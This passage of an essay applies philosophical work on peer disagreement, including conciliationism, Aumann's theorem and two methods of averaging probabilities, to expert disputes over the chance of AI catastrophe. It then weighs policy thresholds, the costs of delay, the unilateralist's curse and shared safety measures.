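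Christensen accepts some of this. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He joked that he was probably still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be."

Conciliationism is hard to apply to itself, but that doesn't justify ignoring opponents. It can still give good advice about disagreements over restaurant bills. Someone who is only half convinced by it still has some reason to move toward an opponent's view, since there is a fair chance that this is the right response. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, adds that some of the difficulties facing the independence principle also face less conciliatory views, because everyone needs some account of how to respond to evidence of their own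 mistakes.

### Aumann's theorem

A mathematical result seems to go further and rule out lasting disagreement. It concerns people's priors, the probabilities they start with before getting any evidence, and their posteriors, the probabilities they hold afterwards. It also uses a strict definition of common knowledge, in which two people both know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

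Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. This is true even if they have seen completely different evidence.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Together they have seen one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

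The exchange is less simple if neither person knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Someone who saw three heads and a tail would also say 2/3, so neither can tell from the estimate alone how much evidence is behind it. They may then need several rounds, each announcing a new estimate after hearing the other's. Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising until they agree.

Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to make two people agree. This game has the same structure as Aumann's own example. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random. Maria learns only whether it is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4), and Tom learns only whether it is 4. Both have to estimate the chance that the number is 1 or 4. The number is 1. Maria says 1/2, as she would for either half. Tom knows only that it isn't 4, so he says 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate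 without hearing it, but they still disagree.

They lack common knowledge of their estimates because Tom can't tell whether Maria knows his. If the number were 3, she would think it might be 4, in which case Tom would be certain. When Tom says "1/3", Maria's estimate doesn't change. But if the number had been 3, she would now know it, and her estimate would drop to zero. So when she repeats "1/2", Tom learns that the number is 1 or 2, and he changes his estimate to 1/2 as well.

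The assumption that matters most for real disputes is that people start with the same priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they should, because two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, noting that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", which might count against Harsanyi. But he thought this evidence inconclusive, because people may also suspect each other of systematic biases.

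### Are disagreements honest?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) use Aumann's theorem to criticise ordinary arguments. They call a disagreement honest if the people in it respect each other's abilities and believe that each is sincerely giving their best estimate of the truth. They review later work showing that the theorem holds without many of its assumptions. People need not be certain that they have heard each other correctly, or know every logical truth. They can even have many biases, provided that each has a rational core that treats information from the rest of the mind as unreliable and weighs it accordingly.

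They also conclude that if Mary and John are both reasoning well and Mary has just given her estimate, she should not be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be higher or lower than hers. If she could, one of them would be failing to use what the other had said. But in real arguments, almost anybody can predict this. In 2023, a worried participant who had just said 25% could have been confident that the sceptic's reply would be well under 1%.

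Weakening the assumption of common priors, however, allows people to disagree for ever if each starts out believing that they reason better than others do. Cowen and Hanson think that such self-favouring assumptions, together with random influences on what people believe, explain most disagreements. Because we disapprove of these assumptions in other people, they tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break standards to which they hold everyone else. They mostly attribute this dishonesty to self-deception rather than lying.

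Some experimental evidence suggests that people give each other too little credit. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave participants enough information to reach agreement, but they kept disagreeing even when everyone knew about the disagreement. Participants made good use of information they received directly, but discounted it when they had to infer it from others' actions. The two economists suggest that people are too sceptical of others' skill at making decisions.

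The charge of dishonesty only partly fits the AI dispute. The two groups in 2023 started from different assumptions about whether survival or disaster is the normal outcome. This is close to what Aumann means by different priors, and it need not involve self-flattery on either side. But a sceptic who grew up among people who distrust grand theories should ask whether they would be just as sceptical had they trained in a safety research group, and a safety researcher should ask whether they would be just as worried had they grown up among such people. If the answer is "probably not", their starting assumption depends partly on where they happened to grow up or train, and it deserves less confidence.

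### Yudkowsky's case against routine deference

If Cowen and Hanson are right, people should defer to others much more than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against this conclusion in the 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He criticised what he called modest epistemology, which Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) loosely summarises as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. The review places the book between too much respect for prestigious institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. The book begins by discussing how often such institutions have harmful incentives, which can preserve mistakes that an informed outsider could spot.

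Yudkowsky's main objection to modesty is that it ignores information. Modesty requires people who think they have good judgement to conclude that they are probably wrong, because most people who think so are wrong. But a person may also know that they have studied statistics, practised forecasting and checked their results. Under probability theory, people should use everything they know, not only the facts they share with cranks. Yudkowsky says that, by modest reasoning, the first superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since everyone who had previously believed themselves superintelligent was mistaken.

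He also argues that nobody defers consistently. Most people believe in God, but atheists who recommend deferring to others do not usually adjust their own view towards that majority's. People who choose which majority to defer to are still relying on their own judgement.

Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent two months writing a lesson on sunk costs (money or effort that can't be recovered), although his colleague Anna Salamon had told him to improvise something and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he was struck that Salamon had heard and understood all his reasons before disagreeing, yet he had still trusted his own judgement over hers. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard him out. By his account, experience had taught him that she was at least as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, though an outsider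 comparing their reputations at the time would have backed him.

A defender of modesty, replying to critics in the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, says Yudkowsky's position requires both that experts do worse than a thoughtful outsider on a reasonably large number of subjects and that the outsider can tell which subjects those are. The first claim could easily be true without the second. The defender found the evidence for the second weak. Of the two main examples in Yudkowsky's book, one, about the Bank of Japan, took its argument from a recognised authority, and the other was a medical treatment tried on a single person. The defender credited Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI.

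Yudkowsky's early concern about AI counts in his favor. In 2005, a person who deferred to most AI researchers would have paid little attention to the danger, and many of the field's leaders now take it seriously. Experts are now divided, so a person who defers to them today would take the danger seriously without being sure of it. This counts against confidently dismissing the danger, and also against Yudkowsky's own view, since he thinks disaster is far more likely than most researchers who share his worry do.

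Deference can also make a group's judgment less accurate. In an example from the essay, Adam gives a claim 80% and Beatrice gives it 40%, but Beatrice then defers halfway and reports 60%. A third person who averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and their own 40% gets 60%. That is higher than the 53% average of the three original opinions because Adam's view has counted one and a half times. Pollsters see a similar problem when firms adjust their results towards everyone else's, which makes the average of all the polls less accurate.

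A simple solution is for a person to keep two probability estimates, one based only on the arguments and evidence they have examined and one that also takes other people's views into account. A safety researcher might say, "The arguments suggest 40% to me, but so many good people disagree that I would bet on 15%." The first estimate is more useful to people collecting opinions, and the second is the one to act on. The surveys of AI researchers asked for a single figure, so the answers probably mix the two.

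### Two ways to average 25% and 0.1%

Even someone who is convinced that they should meet a peer halfway has to decide where halfway is. Take the median estimates from the start of the 2023 study, 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics. The obvious method is to add the two probabilities and divide by two:

(25% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 12.55%, or about 12.6%

The other common method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% is 1 to 3 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

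√(1/3 × 1/999) ≈ 1/54.7

Odds of 1 to 54.7 equal a probability of about 1.8%. The two methods start with the same pair of opinions and treat both people equally, but their answers differ by a factor of seven.

They differ because they measure distance differently. On the ordinary scale, 0.1% and 0.0001% are almost the same. On the log-odds scale, they are about as far apart as 0.1% and 50%, because each gap is roughly a thousandfold change in the odds. The table shows how the result changes with the sceptic's answer when the worried person's answer stays at 25%.

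| Sceptic's estimate | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.06% |
| 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

If people average their probabilities, the result depends mostly on the worried person's estimate, and it hardly matters whether the sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a million. Averaging log-odds instead lets a very confident sceptic pull the result down almost without limit, and a single estimate of 0% or 100% forces the average to that figure, whatever everyone else says. This is a serious weakness of averaging log-odds on a subject where one of the sceptics in 2023 began at 0.0000001%.

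Averaging two people's probabilities makes sense if one of them basically understands the situation and nobody can tell which. The chance of catastrophe is 25% if the worried person is right about how the world works, and 0.1% if the sceptic is. A reader who thinks each is equally likely to be right should average the two and put the chance at about 12.6%.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both people are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and their errors multiply. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, was the product of six probabilities. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith's reasoning but halved each probability would get a total 64 times lower, even though the two would disagree only moderately at each step. If they compromised at each step, the resulting total would be much closer to the log-odds average than to the ordinary average.

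Another advantage of averaging log-odds is that it gives the same result whether people take account of a disagreement before or after learning something new. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, showed that the order matters in Elga's framework, and it also matters when people average probabilities. Suppose the two people see an AI system do something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they average their probabilities first and then allow for the new evidence, they reach 59%. If each revises their own estimate first, to 77% and 1%, the average is 39%. Averaging log-odds gives 15% in either order.

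The gap arises because the second calculation still gives the two people equal weight. The worried person thought a catastrophe more likely, and so predicted the evidence better and should now get more weight. If the weights change accordingly, to about 76% for the worried person and 24% for the other, the second calculation also gives 59%. Averaging probabilities can therefore be consistent, but only if people keep updating the weights as evidence arrives.

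For the two groups of 2023, averaging probabilities, which gives 12.6%, seems the better choice. They disagreed more about which general way of thinking applies to AI than about the size of particular steps, so it makes sense to ask which group has the right picture. Someone who thinks they were making the same calculation with different inputs should prefer the lower figure of 1.8%. Neither figure should be reported as the chance of catastrophe, since the choice of averaging method alone changes the result sevenfold.

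In some disputes, any average of the estimates is also wrong. If two witnesses have separate evidence, and each one's evidence alone would justify moving from 50% to 80%, the combined evidence justifies about 94%, which is higher than either witness's estimate. Elga accordingly treats the equal weight view as a rule about how much to trust an adviser, not a rule for averaging probabilities. How that trust should change one's own estimate depends on what the adviser knows.

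### Why neither side can be nearly certain

Christensen observes that taking disagreement seriously tends to move opinions away from both ends of the scale. A sceptic at 0.1% who allows a 5% chance that the worried person is right should move to about 1.3%, which is 13 times as high. To stay at or below 0.2%, the sceptic would have to give the worried person no more than about a 0.4% chance of being right.

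A person who is 99% sure of doom is in the same position. If an equally well-informed opponent says 5%, this person can stay above 95% only by giving the opponent less than about a 4% chance of being right. Anyone who is nearly certain about AI, in either direction, must therefore be nearly certain that the well-informed people on the other side are mistaken. Under the independence principle, they also need grounds for this that are separate from the disputed arguments. A track record of predicting catastrophes could provide such grounds, but neither side has one.

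A disagreement doesn't show which argument is faulty, just as hearing a friend's answer of $45 doesn't tell Christensen where he went wrong in his sum, or whether he did. Pointing out that LeCun rejects the argument from instrumental convergence, or that Hinton accepts it, doesn't settle whether it is sound. If someone finds a decisive flaw in either side's reasoning, the current division of opinion will quickly stop mattering.

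Moving towards the middle can mean giving up confidence that AI is safe without thinking that disaster is as likely as not. For someone choosing between estimates of 25% and 0.1% for the chance of catastrophe, the middle is around 2% to 13%, which would make it unlikely but far from negligible.

### Are the two sides peers at all?

This assumes that the people who disagree count each other as peers, and Elga thinks that in the most heated disputes they often don't. He imagines Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent, honest and well informed. But they have discussed whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann does not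 expect Beth to be right about it.

Someone could reply that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions and then ask how reliable Beth is. Elga answers that Ann would then have no definite opinion about Beth's reliability in ethics, because she would have set aside the beliefs she would use to judge it. The equal weight view then requires nothing of her. So people don't have to suspend judgement on everything controversial, but they will defer mainly to those who already share most of their views.

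A worried researcher could use Elga's argument against a sceptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments, underestimated recent progress in AI and thinks that switching a machine off would solve the problem. The sceptic could also use it against the researcher, and if both are right to do so, neither has to change their view.

But the two groups of 2023 were closer in their views than Ann and Beth. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people by 2100, and they understood each other's arguments. Experts and superforecasters also had similar overall accuracy in the 2022 tournament, which is another reason for mutual respect and doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI risk. Elga says that when opponents share this much, the equal weight view requires each to give the other significant weight. That weight could be less than half, and even a tenth would move the sceptic from 0.1% to about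 2.6%.

Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that few people are good at judging who their peers are, and warns against simply applying philosophers' advice about idealised cases to real disputes. Because of the bias blind spot, people will probably demote too many opponents and promote too many allies. Someone who concludes that nobody on the other side is a peer should suspect that they have done this.

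Most readers, unlike Ann, are not experts on AI and have no long chain of reasoning of their own to defend. Even Kelly, the strongest critic of splitting the difference, thinks 50% is as reasonable an answer as any for an outsider who knows only that one well-informed person says 20% and another, equally well-informed, says 80%. Someone who has spent years on the arguments may be entitled to favour their own reading of them, but someone who has read two articles and a few posts has much less basis for doing so and should be quicker to change their view.

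## What should be done while experts disagree?

People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can still agree on many policy measures. A measure is worth taking if the probability is above some threshold, and two very different estimates can both be above it.

### When the probability matters

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L units. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the measure saves p × L ÷ 10 units on average, which is more than it costs if p is above 10 ÷ L.

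The table applies this rule to the median sceptic and the median worried participant of the 2023 study, who began at 0.1% and 25%.

| Loss L | Threshold | Average saving at 0.1% | Average saving at 25% | Who should support the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2,500 | Both |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 25 | Only the worried person |
| 100 | 10% | 0.01 | 2.5 | Only the worried person |
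| 20 | 50% | 0.002 | 0.5 | Neither |

Their disagreement matters only in the two middle rows, where the threshold lies between their estimates. Averaging the two estimates gives 1.8% or 12.6%, depending on the method, so the choice of method matters if the threshold is 10% but not if it is 1%.

L is expressed in multiples of the measure's cost, so a large L can mean either a terrible catastrophe or a cheap measure. The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If it removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold in the first row would rise from 0.01% to 1%, and the two people would disagree about whether to adopt it. Side benefits lower the threshold. A safety audit that also finds ordinary security holes may be worth its cost even if the chance of catastrophe is zero.

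### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such probabilities. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good track record.

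A forecaster can make very large errors about rare events without their track record showing it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, that forecaster overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. Yet we would need to compare around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, or around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the accurate forecaster score better.

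They also object on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better explanation than somebody's hunch, so they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but to reject limits on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

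A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that limits are unnecessary or harmful either. Hickman, who was working for the forecasting site Metaculus at the time, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events can still be useful for policy.

The threshold rule supports Hickman when the threshold is very low. A government that rejects the measure in the first row is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%, even if it never states a number. It can recognize that this is a confident bet without having a precise estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor have a much better case when the threshold is 10%, because well-informed estimates fall on both sides of it and nobody can show which are right.

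Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking experts not only how probable a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Going by those faces, a reasonable person might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one face is certain to have a star, and as many as four could, so the probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower number "belief" and the higher one "plausibility", and the gap between them is ignorance.

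Two experts could therefore both say 25% but mean very different things. One might have belief and plausibility both at 25% because they have all the relevant evidence. The other might have a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% because they know almost nothing. Lohn suggests that so much ignorance could justify a more aggressive policy, while Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same ignorance and argue for a less aggressive one. Neither conclusion follows from ignorance alone. When we know very little, a safety measure could also plausibly backfire. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility figures would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

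### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Under this rule, the threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes L enormous. If L is a trillion, the measure is worth taking even if the chance of catastrophe is one in 100 billion. This is awkward, because the same reasoning would justify spending money to prevent any invented disaster, as long as it was big enough.

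Narayanan and Kapoor think reasoning like Pascal's wager convinces some people in AI safety that it should be society's top priority. Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the reward would be infinite.

People are right to distrust arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. At odds of one in 100 billion, nobody can tell whether a measure is more likely to prevent a disaster or to cause one, for example by handing the lead to a more careless developer. But the dispute over AI is mostly about much larger probabilities. The median sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. If it would kill eight billion people, removing a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. This assumes that the measure works, and people should ask for good evidence of that before they spend much on it.

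### What does delay cost?

Slowing AI down could also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have about 1,400, because they would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if

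(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, and finds that the best delay is usually under ten years. The delay is short if safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon falls. It is often short if the research moves very slowly too, because waiting gains little. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom also thinks badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

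The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's formula does have disturbing implications. Another critic noticed that it would favour killing 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400 more years each, since average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now, and notes that counting future generations can justify very long delays. When posting the paper online, Bostrom warned that it leaves out factors that matter to the overall answer.

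Still, the death toll gives a rough threshold for delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 25% needs the extra year to remove about 3% of the risk, which seems achievable. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the delay even if it would remove the risk completely. If, more realistically, superintelligence would have saved only a tenth of those people, the person at 0.1% would still need the delay to remove nearly 80% of the risk. Two people with these estimates can therefore consistently agree about audits and disagree about a slowdown.

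### The most optimistic actor decides

A threshold helps a single decision-maker, but several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and any of them could go ahead without the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if each actor follows its own judgement, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to decide for everybody.

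They give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In their model, a project has a true value of −1, so it should not go ahead. Each actor's estimate of that value has a random error, typically about 1 in size and equally likely to be in either direction. A single actor wrongly thinks the project is worthwhile 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

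The actors can protect themselves by sharing what they know, by voting, or by leaving the decision to an institution they all accept. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar could agree on safety guidelines, which it did the following February. Actors who can't communicate can each require a higher estimated value before they act. In one version of the model, two actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and four actors only if they estimate it at more than 1. So if a lab thinks its next system is safe enough but sees equally capable rivals holding back, it should take their restraint as a reason to doubt its own judgment.

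The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one actor can block a project. A slowdown that needs every leading developer to take part will fail if the least worried one refuses.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that lone dissenters have often been right in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. The essay recommends arguing about specific harms instead. That is good advice for most subjects, but people may not be able to learn from losing control of a superintelligence and try again, as they could after most past mistakes. A commenter under the essay suggests the sensible compromise that people should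 think independently but act together.

The model is also simpler than the AI industry. Labs read much of the same research, so they will often make the same mistakes. Extra labs then add less risk than the model implies. But labs also want profits, a reason to go ahead that the model leaves out.

### Two players and one button

Conitzer considers two players who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each player who starts it gains 1 but causes expected damage r to both players.

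| Damage r | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Each gains 1/2 | Starter gains 3/4, other loses 1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Each loses 1/2 | Starter gains 1/4, other loses 3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Each loses 2 | Starter loses 1/2, other loses 3/2 | 0 |

If r is 1/4, both players should start, and both are better off for it. If r is 3/2, a player does worse by starting, whatever the other does. If r is 3/4, or any other value between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by starting but both would prefer that neither did. Martin thinks the leading AI companies see their own situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

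These figures assume that two processes do twice the damage of one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improvement is either always disastrous or always harmless, so a second process adds no risk. With r at 3/2, a player should then hold back if the other does, but start if the other starts, because any damage will happen anyway. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one will light candles regardless, the other might as well light some too, though both would much rather have no candles.

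In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, each player wants to keep the promise as long as the other does, so reliable inspections might be enough.

Conitzer gives both players the same r, but because experts disagree, it may be worth trying different values. Suppose one player believes r is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The first will start. If the risks aren't additive, the second then expects to lose 1/2 by joining in and 3/2 by holding back, so it joins in. The optimist has again decided for both players, since both processes go ahead even though one player thinks they are a terrible idea.

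### What both sides already support

In November 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* and the two behind *AI as Normal Technology* published a list of points they agree on. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the list grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

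| Both groups support | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
| Research on alignment, and treating every AI system as possibly misaligned | The *AI 2027* group expects other safeguards to fail against superhuman AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them |
| Keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | The *AI 2027* group might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
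| Openness about safety measures, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | No difference stated |
| More technical expertise in government | No difference stated |
| Watching for rapid AI progress in secret | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion or run into bottlenecks |

Most of these measures would cost far less than even a moderate disaster, and several would be useful without one. They are therefore worth taking even if a disaster is very unlikely, and people can support them without agreeing about extinction risk. In 2023, most AI researchers wanted more safety research, though they gave widely different probabilities of catastrophe.

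Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. Both groups expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 it solved famous problems in mathematics. The shared policies don't depend on that forecast, and faster progress makes them more urgent.

### Where agreement stops

The joint list does not include slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China and would have companies disclose everything except the trained models.

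Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they would rather rely on resilience. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them low priority. This is largely the dispute over unreliable probabilities again. A long slowdown has large downsides, so only a high risk would justify it, and estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that threshold.

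Narayanan and the AI Futures Project may be closer on self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan also writes that people need enough points of oversight in AI research to stay in control, and that they could lose control in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successors unaided. Narayanan thinks regulating this loop is arguably better than limiting computing power. The AI Futures Project fears the same loop, so both might support a rule that people must approve each new generation of AI, even if they disagree about how soon AI could build one without human help.

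Governments could also prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. They could fund ways to check what other countries' data centres are doing, and agree in advance which events would trigger limits. *Pacing the Frontier* requests something similar. Preparing would take time, because slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). But preparing costs far less than stopping, so much weaker evidence of danger would justify it. Even a sceptic who thinks the limits will never be needed could support preparing in case they are wrong.
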